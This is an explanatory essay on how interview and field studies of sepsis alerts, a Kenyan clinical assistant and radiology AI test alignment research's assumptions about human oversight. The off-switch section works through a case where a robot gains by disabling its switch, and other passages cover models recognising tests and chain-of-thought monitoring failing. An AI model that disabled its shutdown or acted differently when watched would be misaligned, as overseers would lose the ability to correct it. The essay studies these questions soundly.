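# What Interviews with People Who Deploy AI Show About the Assumptions of Alignment Research

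## What alignment research assumes about human oversight, and what interviews can test

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and of finding out when they do not. Much of it begins with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm, by what steps, and what defences exist. Researchers then design evaluations, which are planned tests of what a system can do or tends to do, and developers usually run them before release. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing the worst harms from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches highly skilled people across most mental work. One of its examples is an amateur who builds a biological weapon with an AI system's help. It would be unethical to test this by having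 an amateur build a weapon, so evaluators check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen.

In these threat models, people are partly a defence. Oversight is everything they do before, during and after a system acts to keep its behaviour acceptable. It includes verification (finding out whether a particular output or action is correct) and intervention (stopping, correcting or overriding the system, or withdrawing it from use). Many of the people who do this work are employed by the system's deployer rather than its developer. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, a bank or a child welfare agency. Other researchers have interviewed these people and sometimes watched them at work, and their findings bear on six assumptions that alignment research tends to make about human oversight.

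| Assumption | What it says |
|---|---|
| Attention | Someone is watching the system and has time to do so |
| Judgement | The overseer can tell good output from bad, alone or with help |
| Authority | The overseer can stop or correct the system, and stopping is safe |
| Access | The overseer can see the model, its reasoning and its changes |
| Sameness | What developers tested is what people use |
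| Source of harm | The dangers to model are a system's own aims or a hostile user |

Few researchers would sign all six without reservations, and several of the best-documented doubts come from inside the field.

### Which harms count

Shah and colleagues sort AI risks by cause, because different causes call for different defences. In misuse, a user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for instance by confidently giving a wrong answer that people fail to catch when they check it, even though the system has the information to recognise the error. In a mistake, the system causes harm that it did not foresee. Their example is an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools) that runs a power grid and overloads a line because it does not know the line needs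 maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

The plan covers misuse and misalignment but not mistakes or structural risks. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, already makes severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well on AI. They leave out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can hardly supply. Both exclusions depend on limiting the plan to severe harm, meaning harm to humanity at large. A self-driving car crash does not qualify, because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes.

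This choice of scope is defensible, but it affects method. On their account, misalignment is a property of the model, so "examining the model is sufficient to assess misalignment", at least for specific inputs. Assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks requires looking at how and where people use the system. A research programme that puts misalignment first can therefore do much of its work without studying the places where AI is used, such as hospitals.

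The boundary is less clear than the four headings suggest. The definition of misalignment covers a lending system that disproportionately rejects minority applicants because of a bias inside the model, a problem that falls within a bank's ordinary business. The discussion of mistakes includes a hospital example, in which a system that reads only the digital record will miss key facts that clinicians often pass on by word of mouth.

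### Watching and judging

The assumption that overseers pay attention is easiest to see in how many AI agents already work. Shah and colleagues suggest training systems to check with the user before any important and irreversible action. They also describe a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe, which relies on supervisors noticing and correcting any harmful output in time.

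Researchers have long treated human overseers' attention as scarce. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of how reliably companies can deploy agents, traces the idea that supervision is a costly resource that must be budgeted back to scalable oversight, the branch of alignment research that asks how people can supervise systems more capable than they are. Shah and colleagues would have AI do much of the monitoring, with an inexpensive monitor screening outputs and passing suspicious ones to a more capable monitor. The assumption that attention is scarce matters more when a product asks its user for permission. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect evidence that users who approve one prompt after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also argue that long use of AI erodes the skills an overseer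 needs. However, this is a position paper, and much of its evidence on skill loss comes from settings other than the supervision of agents.

Researchers have done far more experiments on judgement, most of them using a design called sandwiching. They choose a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then supervise the model. They can question it freely but cannot consult the experts, who only mark the result at the end. The non-experts are therefore in roughly the position everyone would be in with a system that outperformed all experts.

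*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early trial of the idea with ten recruits, five for each of two tasks. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. The other used QuALITY, which tests comprehension of a story of about 5,000 words. The study set a five-minute limit, too short to read the whole story. Participants answered 100 questions with a chat assistant's help and a different 100 without it.

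| Percentage correct | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledged limits to this result. They dropped one participant from each task who did far better alone than the other four, because the experiment required participants who knew less than the model. They also showed the right answer after every question, which nobody could do when supervising a system on questions with no known answer. Participants were overconfident as a group. On the exam questions where their combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues concluded that their results were not strong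 enough to justify using the method in high-stakes situations.

Later work gives more reason for caution. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the Bowman data and found that, on the exam questions, assisted participants were less likely to be right when they talked to the model for more than one turn. If participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise went with the model, that would explain some of the original gain. This strategy takes no skill at spotting the model's errors, and it helps less as models come to know more of what people know. In two studies of their own, Recchia and colleagues found no overall advantage for the simple forms of help they tried. Reading arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but people who researched the model's claims online became more confident in both its right and wrong answers.

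A more elaborate method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. The latest result, from experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, is more encouraging for human judges and is stated in the paper's title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). However, earlier work summarised in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that every oversight method tested, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

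These experiments ensure that participants are attentive and test only their judgement. Bowman and colleagues paid at least $20 an hour, their participants had one job, and every question had a correct answer. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a task closer to office work. A non-expert guides a model through writing a software requirements document and may lack the "cognitive bandwidth" to check the result. But according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise agents, most research on oversight either uses artificial verification tasks or stays conceptual, and work on what users actually do has only begun.

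### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have reason to let a person turn it off. In the model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, but it has only a probability distribution over U. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets the action proceed, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

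The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone, written Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. A perfectly rational human lets the action proceed exactly when U is not negative, so

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E is the average over the robot's probabilities. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some chance to both good and bad outcomes. Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the human blocks the bad case, and Δ is therefore 4.

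But the human has to be reasonably good at deciding. If the human decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. Once e exceeds one third, this falls below 4, and the robot does better for the human by disabling the switch. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make errors more likely when less is at stake; the constant rate here simplifies the arithmetic.) Their example is an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult aboard, where it would be irresponsible to put an off switch within the child's reach. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds that with an imperfectly rational human, a robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

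Researchers in this line of work openly doubt the overseer's judgement, but they assume that a human is present, hears of the action before it starts, may press the switch without asking anyone, and has a switch that works. Setting the value of switching off to 0 is only a convention for measuring U, but the pause before the action is a real assumption. Because the robot waits, nothing is in motion when the human says no, which isn't true of a car at speed.

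In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework that draws on psychology, law and computer science, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat the overseer's position as one that an organisation has to create by assigning the role, training the person and allowing the time. They write that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have enough control to take it. Making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates an illusion of human control.

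### Seeing inside the model, and testing it beforehand

Shah and colleagues state the access assumption in its purest form, which they call informed oversight. In principle, they say, misalignment would be impossible if overseers knew everything the system "knew" when it produced an output and always endorsed outputs correctly, but they do not know whether this will work in practice. They thought interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, was still too undeveloped to give overseers that knowledge.

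A more practical way to see how a model reasons is to read its reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, among others, calls the opportunity to monitor these traces "new and fragile". *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail: the trace may omit what matters, it may be illegible, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear trace. Omission is the most pressing of these because recent models can do more without writing their reasoning down. The paper also reports that developers can train models to leave more informative traces, but it is not yet known how well the gains survive further training.

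Even a perfect trace helps only people who have access to it. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only developers have the full logs of how people use their models, the reports of safety incidents and the datasets used for later adjustments. A deployer that rents a model has only its own records and what the developer chooses to tell it about changes.

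Researchers have openly criticised the assumption that models behave the same in tests and in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between tests before release and behaviour afterwards, and cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. Part of the problem is the format of the test. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signals consistent with such recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

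Developers are trying to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. Tool use remains the hardest case, because a faithful replay may have to rebuild files and systems that have since changed. The method makes the model's side of the test more realistic, but it cannot reproduce the workload, staffing or habits of the people who will receive the output.

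### How many safety papers study people or systems in use

Strauss and colleagues gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 of them, about one in eight, as research on safety and reliability. Within that group, company research increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation.

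In a newer count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 as safety research. Of these, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, about 1.1% included a study of people, 0.8% drew on deployed systems and 0.4% audited a system. Among papers on AI ethics, which concern harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, 10.5% included a study of people, 4.8% drew on deployed systems and 4.9% audited a system.

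Both counts are imprecise. Both teams used language models to sort papers by title and abstract, so they may have missed small human studies inside technical papers. Silva and Oduro, who argue more broadly that safety research neglects harm to Black people, deliberately defined safety narrowly and classified work on the robustness and explanation of deployed models separately. This lowers the share of safety papers with evidence from deployment. Their corpus also omits work that AI companies publish only on their own websites. Even if there were three times as many human studies as counted, their share would still be about 3%.

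### What interviews can and cannot test

Interview studies fill part of this gap. Researchers typically recruit a few dozen people who do a particular job, often through employers, professional contacts or earlier participants, and choose them for what they know rather than at random. They ask prepared questions and follow up on the answers. Then they code the transcripts by attaching short labels to passages, grouping the labels into themes, and revising the themes as they read on.

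Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies of practitioners, of which 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average. They coded the papers the way researchers code interview transcripts. Two authors annotated the papers and drafted themes. The others each took five papers, tried to fit their notes into those themes, and proposed new themes for notes that did not fit. The first two then worked through the remaining papers. Direct observation was rare, with only three of the 161 papers reporting contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while watching them work.

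The review also has little evidence about some groups. By its main count, about 80% of the studies included participants from the United States (a later passage gives 38%), and nine included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues excluded studies that covered only public-sector developers and studies that covered only end users, such as caseworkers who see a risk score or nurses who answer an alert. Evidence about end users is in separate literatures on medicine, social work and transport.

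None of this material can show how common a practice is. Twenty-seven bankers who agreed to talk are not a representative sample of banks, so a finding about "most participants" applies only to the people interviewed. People also misremember, protect their employers and present themselves favorably. This matters for the review's finding that practitioners have become more aware of responsible AI, because part of the evidence is what practitioners say about themselves.

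Interviews are better at testing general assumptions. If a safety argument requires that the overseer can halt the system, one well-described hospital where nobody on shift is allowed to halt it is enough to show that the requirement can fail, and the account will often explain why. Interviews suit assumptions about attention, authority and access because people know these things about their own jobs. Judgement is harder to test, because a clinician can say whether and how they check an output but not how many errors they missed. Counting those errors requires a comparison with ground truth, the answer that researchers treat as correct. As for sameness, staff may notice that a system behaves differently after an update without knowing what changed.

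Interviews can only partly test assumptions about the source of harm. Practitioners can describe the failures they have met, and their accounts are good evidence that such failures occur. But overseers cannot report a deception they did not detect, so the absence of such reports is only weak evidence that AI systems do not deceive them. Whether practitioners' accounts bear on threats from more capable AI is a separate question.

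## Clinical alerts: who responds when a model warns of danger

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can cause organ failure, and it is the leading cause of death in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have tried for years to detect it with software that reads patients' records and raises an alarm. These alarms test the attention and authority assumptions, because a warning helps a patient only if somebody notices it and somebody with the authority to treat acts on it. Unlike blocking the robot in the off-switch game, rejecting an alert can do harm, because a sick patient may go untreated.

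### From score to treatment at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina started using a system called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. An earlier alert, a pop-up in the electronic record, had appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and clinicians cancelled 86% of its notifications. This is an example of alert fatigue, in which people who receive a stream of warnings, most of them wrong or redundant, start to ignore them. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) explain that they and the rest of the development team responded by sending the new system's alerts to a nurse, who would screen them and telephone the doctor.

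Every hour the model scores each adult in the emergency department for the risk of meeting sepsis criteria within the next four hours. It is a neural network that the team trained on 32 million data points from Duke's own patients. Anyone scoring above 60% appears on a tablet as a red card. A separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria and shows them as black cards. A rapid response nurse monitors the tablet from outside the department while also attending to urgent cases across the hospital. The nurse, who may not diagnose or treat sepsis, phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient's care. The nurse moves the card to a treatment list only if the physician agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, and then follows up on the tests and drugs due within three and six hours.

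Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that they decided a single nurse should ideally handle up to four high-risk alerts an hour. On an average day, the department had some 200 visits, with about 14 patients meeting the sepsis criteria and about 7 at high risk. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. Even so, only 20% of alerts at the red-card threshold were correct.

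### What the nurses added

An anthropologist with independent funding conducted 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation during the project. In early 2019, a few months after the launch, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). People who built Sepsis Watch co-wrote both studies, and 4 of Sandhu's 15 interviewees had helped to develop it, so their praise for the system is less credible than their accounts of friction.

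The original design had the nurse see a card and call the doctor, but many nurses first opened the patient's full record, read the notes and test results, and prepared for the doctor's questions. Sendak and colleagues acknowledge that the design team had not described this step before the launch. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues about mentioning a detail from the record early in the conversation to show it was not "a cold call". Nurses also saved up patients from the same part of the department to discuss in one call, avoided calling in the minutes before a shift change, and asked whether it was a good time to talk.

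Elish and Watkins (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, call this repair work. They argue that a new AI system breaks working relationships, which somebody has to mend before the system can do its job, and that nurses did most of the mending at Duke. This included emotional labour, since a nurse had to ring a doctor, who was more senior and often a stranger, and suggest that a patient might have a condition the doctor had not yet treated. *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society event about the same research, describes nurses asking how physicians were to gauge their mood. Measurements of the model's accuracy leave out this work, though it partly determined whether a correct score reached the patient.

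The repairs had drawbacks. Some nurses were uncomfortable assessing newly arrived patients with little in their records, so they waited for more results before calling and lost some of the early warning the model was meant to provide. Doctors also asked why a patient had scored as high risk, and the nurses could not tell them. Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, recalls in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm". The team had given explanations low priority, partly because experts disagree about what sepsis is and because treatment is much the same whatever the cause.

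### Watching without the right to treat

At Duke, the nurses watching the alerts could not act on them and had to call physicians who were busy with other patients. One nurse described calling physicians who were in the middle of a resuscitation, and waiting an hour or two to reach them. Physicians complained that every call disrupted their work, though they also said that a human voice got their attention at once and tired them less than pop-ups did. Sometimes they learned nothing new from the call. One physician had noticed that ordering blood cultures, a test for infection, seemed to bring a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. This is plausible because the model's inputs include tests and treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis.

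When a physician said no, the nurse generally accepted the decision. "I don't try to argue with them," one told Sandhu and colleagues, pointing out that the doctor knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a screen. Four in five red cards were wrong, so deferring to the physician is usually right, but it is less clear what protects the patient when the card is correct. Another nurse thought it would be hard to press for antibiotics with emergency doctors who did not know the rapid response team, and easier if the two groups worked side by side.

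In the first weeks, some doctors asked whether the calls had to do with lawsuits, because they feared a malpractice claim if they declined to treat and the patient then developed sepsis. Rejected alerts could still affect care, since physicians who did not trust a score reported watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner.

A governance committee of senior nurses, doctors and managers had authority over Sepsis Watch itself and approved changes to the software and the workflow. Before the launch, the clinical team had set targets for improvement and talked frankly about switching the system off if it missed them. The committee acted on complaints from frontline staff. At first, the rapid response nurse reported outstanding treatments to a charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. Later, the rapid response nurse called the bedside nurse directly. After the interviews,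 the team also stopped the calls about patients whose doctors had already started treatment or clearly ruled out sepsis.

These accounts describe the first months of one system in one emergency department. Neither interview study measured whether patients did better, and the team registered a separate before-and-after trial to test that. Hospitals also differ in who may do what after an alert. At Duke, a nurse relayed the alert to a doctor as a suggestion. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* opens with a sepsis flag appearing while Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, listened to an ambulance crew's report. A charge nurse, his superior, responded to the flag by telling him to take the patient to a room immediately.

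### How many alerts for one true case

Epic Systems, a large vendor of electronic health records, supplies a sepsis model with its software. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), the best-known independent test, covered 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model raised alerts in 6,971 of them (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

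The model caught the other 843 cases, which gives it a sensitivity (the share of true cases that a test finds) of 33%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was 843 out of 6,971, or about 12%. Dividing 1 by that value shows that a clinician has to check a little over 8 alerted patients, on average, to find one true case.

Even this figure overstates the model's usefulness, because doctors had already recognised many of those 843 patients. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics on time. That means checking 38 patients (6,971 divided by 183) for each one whose care the alert might have changed.

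Epic objected, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, that the study had used a low alert threshold, which would produce more false positives. A low threshold has that effect in any such model, but a higher one would have missed even more than two thirds of the cases. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who led the study, attributes the disagreement to definitions. He accepts that Epic's own analysis was not wrong but considers its definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to doctors. People overseeing a sepsis model therefore have no undisputed ground truth to check it against.

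The 2021 figures describe a model that Epic has since rebuilt. Version 2 came out in 2022, uses a different statistical method, and lets each hospital adjust it to local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2 beat version 1 on every measure in a test on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using version 1.

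*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes a third test, in which version 2 ran without local adjustment at three hospitals near Boston, with the alerts hidden from staff.

| Epic model and setting | Sensitivity | Alerts correct, counted by patient | Patients to check per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
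| Version 1, Michigan (2021 study) | 33% | 12% | 8 |
| Version 1, four health systems | 60% | 7–14% | 7–14 |
| Version 2, four health systems | 60% | 13–26% | 4–8 |
| Version 2, Boston area | 62% | 14.5% | 7 |

Most of the remaining false alarms occur because sepsis is rare. When a condition is rare, a model can score well on the usual measures of accuracy and still be wrong in most of its alerts. In the newer study, 41 of every 1,000 patients at Michigan developed sepsis. Version 2 found 60% of them, about 25 people. It also wrongly flagged 17% of the other 959, about 163 people, so only 25 of 188 alerts, or 13%, were correct.

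The table also counts each patient once, but staff can get repeated alerts for the same patient because Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Wong and colleagues counted each score above the threshold separately and found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Tuttle and colleagues took the highest recent score each hour, checked for sepsis over the next eight hours, and found 24 false alerts for every true one.

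The obvious response is to silence repeated alerts, but the two teams disagree about how well this works. Wong and colleagues recommend it because they found that muting alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced their number, though it did not make them more accurate. At the Boston hospitals, muting alerts for the same period reduced the model's ability to rank patients by risk almost to chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that when a patient later develops sepsis, an early false alarm can suppress a later, useful alert. Their version of the model had not been adjusted locally, so muting may do less damage elsewhere. Still, a hospital that mutes alerts should test the model with muting as well as without it.

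About 20% of Sepsis Watch's red-card warnings were correct, so finding each true case took about five checks, which is within the range for Epic's version 2. The comparison is rough because the definitions of sepsis differ. Still, a false-alarm rate about this high was workable at Duke when one nurse screened about 21 patients a day before anyone interrupted a doctor, which required the hospital to pay for the nurse's time.

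The same arithmetic applies to software that screens an AI agent's actions and refers suspicious ones to a person. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 actions, it would flag 90 harmful and 999 harmless, so the reviewer would check about 12 flagged actions for each harmful one. The second, more capable monitor that Shah and colleagues propose would reduce that load, much as the nurse did by reading the record. Someone would still need the time to review the remaining flags and the authority to stop the agent.

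### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health is a private company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who hold a degree in clinical care but are not medical doctors. They decide on treatment themselves, so authority was not the obstacle it had been for Duke's nurses. In 2024 they had a tool called AI Consult, which sent the notes from a visit to GPT-4, a language model, and returned comments on the diagnosis, tests or treatment. The tool ran only when a clinician pressed a button, so its effect depended on whether clinicians chose to use it.

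In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed logs of 258,106 visits over eight months and gathered accounts from 42 staff through interviews and group discussion. These were 26 clinical officers, 10 clinic managers, 4 nurses, a quality manager and an analyst. PATH, a global health organisation, ran the fieldwork and drew participants at random from eight clinics that it had chosen to include both heavy and light users. With this sampling, the researchers were less likely than those in most interview studies to hear only from enthusiasts, although Penda staff were among the authors.

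Use of the tool rose from 4% of visits to 47%. Interviewees credited training and support from colleagues, and some admitted they had at first feared the tool would replace them. They used it to get second opinions, to catch steps they might have overlooked, and to learn. Thirteen said it saved them from walking to another room to ask a colleague, while nine thought it could lengthen a consultation. Clinicians chose the one-paragraph summary in 61% of interactions.

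The clinicians did not use the tool when a case looked familiar, and network failures delayed its answers. They also had reason to reject some of its advice, because it recommended drugs that were unavailable in Kenya and departed from national guidelines on matters such as fluids for dehydration. Four interviewees said it misidentified medicines, for example by treating a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. The clinicians could catch such errors because they knew the local products and rules, which a general test of the model would be unlikely to cover.

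A tool that gives advice only on request can miss confident mistakes that a pop-up could catch, because clinicians ask for help when they are unsure. Obong'o and colleagues recognise this as a problem of overconfidence and recommend alternatives to relying on clinicians to request help. They report that Penda's second version takes this problem into account. Designers of a version that gives unrequested advice will have to deal with alert fatigue instead.

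The study shows that clinicians adopted the tool, but not whether their decisions improved, because it did not measure clinical errors or patient outcomes. The clinicians' ratings don't show this either. Although 99.5% of the ratings were positive, clinicians rated the tool in only 31% of the visits where they used it, or about 7% of all visits. A clinician who accepted a plausible but wrong suggestion would also have had no reason to give it a thumbs down.

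## Radiology and radiotherapy: checking AI when the right answer is uncertain

Radiologists diagnose disease from medical images, and most medical AI products are made for them. By December 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,016 devices that use AI, 777 of them for radiology (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*). A year later the total had passed 1,451 (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*).

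Radiology is a good test of the judgement assumption because the overseers are so well trained. US radiologists study for at least six years after medical school, so they should be able to tell good output from bad if anyone can. But they have no confirmed answer to check against when they make a diagnosis, and in many cases they never find out whether they were right.

### Three departments and their AI tools

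For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months in 2019 at a large US teaching hospital that they call Urbanside. They watched 40 radiologists for more than 500 hours and conducted 33 interviews, 21 of them informal conversations during work or short breaks. They studied three departments. One looked for lung cancer on CT scans, which combine many X-ray slices into a three-dimensional picture, and another looked for breast cancer on mammograms. The third estimated children's bone age, a measure of skeletal maturity that helps doctors decide whether to treat delayed growth.

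Each department had a neural network that had performed about as well as radiologists in published studies but gave no reasons for its results. The radiologists formed their own opinion first and then looked at the tool's result. In all three departments, the result differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed.

The lung radiologists investigated these disagreements. Their tool circled possible nodules, small growths that may be cancerous, and often circled spots that the radiologist had not picked out. The radiologist would then zoom in, change the contrast, compare earlier scans and scroll through the neighbouring slices, since a spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a blood vessel. One radiologist who found three unexpected circles rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. When the tool failed to load for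 another radiologist, they messaged and phoned a technician. They eventually finished the case without it, but were reluctant to do so because "every now and then it picks up something real".

The breast radiologists each assessed more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes per case on average. Their tool also marked many spots that they had judged normal, and they usually dismissed these after a quick look. If they were worried about a spot that the tool had not marked, they disregarded the missing mark. In one such case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images, and a colleague then judged the spot benign. Relying on the tool might have spared the patient a second visit, but Lebovitz and colleagues point out that nobody could know which judgment was right without long-term health records.

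In the bone age department, radiologists compared an X-ray of the child's hand with textbook images at one-year intervals. The AI tool gave its answers in years and months, a precision the radiologists could neither match nor explain. One radiologist estimated a child's bone age at between 8 and 9, then saw that the tool's estimate was close to 10. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new, and kept her estimate.

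### Why only the lung radiologists questioned their tool

The three groups had similar attitudes to AI, and senior and junior staff used the tools in similar ways. Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three other explanations. The lung radiologists believed their tool saw things they missed, while most of the breast radiologists thought theirs only added work. The breast radiologists were also under extreme time pressure. Finally, a CT scan gives a radiologist much more to examine after a disagreement than a single X-ray does. Because the three departments differed in several ways at once, the study cannot show which explanation matters most.

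Still, the bone age cases show that expertise is not enough for verification. The radiologists knew how to read a hand X-ray but had no further evidence to settle a disagreement. A map of the parts of the image that most influenced the result might have helped. Such maps were technically possible for this tool, but Urbanside had not installed them, so the access assumption failed for a practical reason.

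Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when experts cannot relate an AI system's output to their own knowledge, a "human in the loop" arrangement is close to automation. That is true of experts who accept results without examining them, but the breast and bone age radiologists mostly kept their own readings. Their patients therefore got roughly the diagnosis they would have had without AI, after a little more work. This protects patients from the tool's mistakes but also prevents them from benefiting from its correct warnings.

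### How good are the labels?

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), the same researchers, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, studied how the hospital chose its tools. They followed 23 managers, nearly all of them practising radiologists, through 31 meetings about five AI tools. The managers began with a published score called the AUC. For a tool that detects disease, the AUC is the probability that the tool will rate a randomly chosen patient with the disease as more likely to have it than a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

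| Tool | Published score | Ground truth behind the score | Result of the hospital's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79–0.91 (similar measure) | One expert's outline, revised by a specialist | Went forward |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists' estimates | Went forward |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85–0.97 | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Went forward |
| Mammogram | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Unclear |
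| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Laboratory results or one-year follow-up | Unclear |

The hospital then tried each tool on its own cases, using its own experts' judgments as the ground truth, and none of the five met expectations. The brain tumour tool included part of a patient's scalp in the tumour. Looking for explanations, the managers found that the published tests differed from real practice. Radiologists in the mammogram study had deliberately worked without patients' earlier images, although the profession regards failing to check them as malpractice. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and no clinical history.

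Eventually the managers began to doubt their own labels. They projected one of the hospital's brain tumour outlines on a screen and found patchy areas in it, then discovered that they would each have drawn the tumour differently. Neuroradiology has several accepted standards for this task that produce different outlines. Bone age labels were similarly uncertain, because radiologists disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings.

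A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the question is whether a scan shows disease, the experts' labels are right 90% of the time, and an AI tool is right 95% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the tool agrees with the labels when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

The tool is more accurate than the experts but scores only 86% against their labels. A perfect tool would score 90%, while one that copied every expert decision, including the mistakes, would score 100%. A tool's score can also fall when a hospital uses its own experts' labels instead, even if the tool is no less accurate there.

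Some errors are still obvious under any standard, such as mistaking a scalp for a tumour. Labels also vary in quality. The mammogram tool's published score was based on biopsies, which are more reliable than opinion. Urbanside relied on one radiologist's judgement for most of its test cases because biopsies and long follow-up are expensive and hard to obtain. The hospital's result was more relevant to its own patients but used less reliable labels, so it is hard to say which result the managers should have believed.

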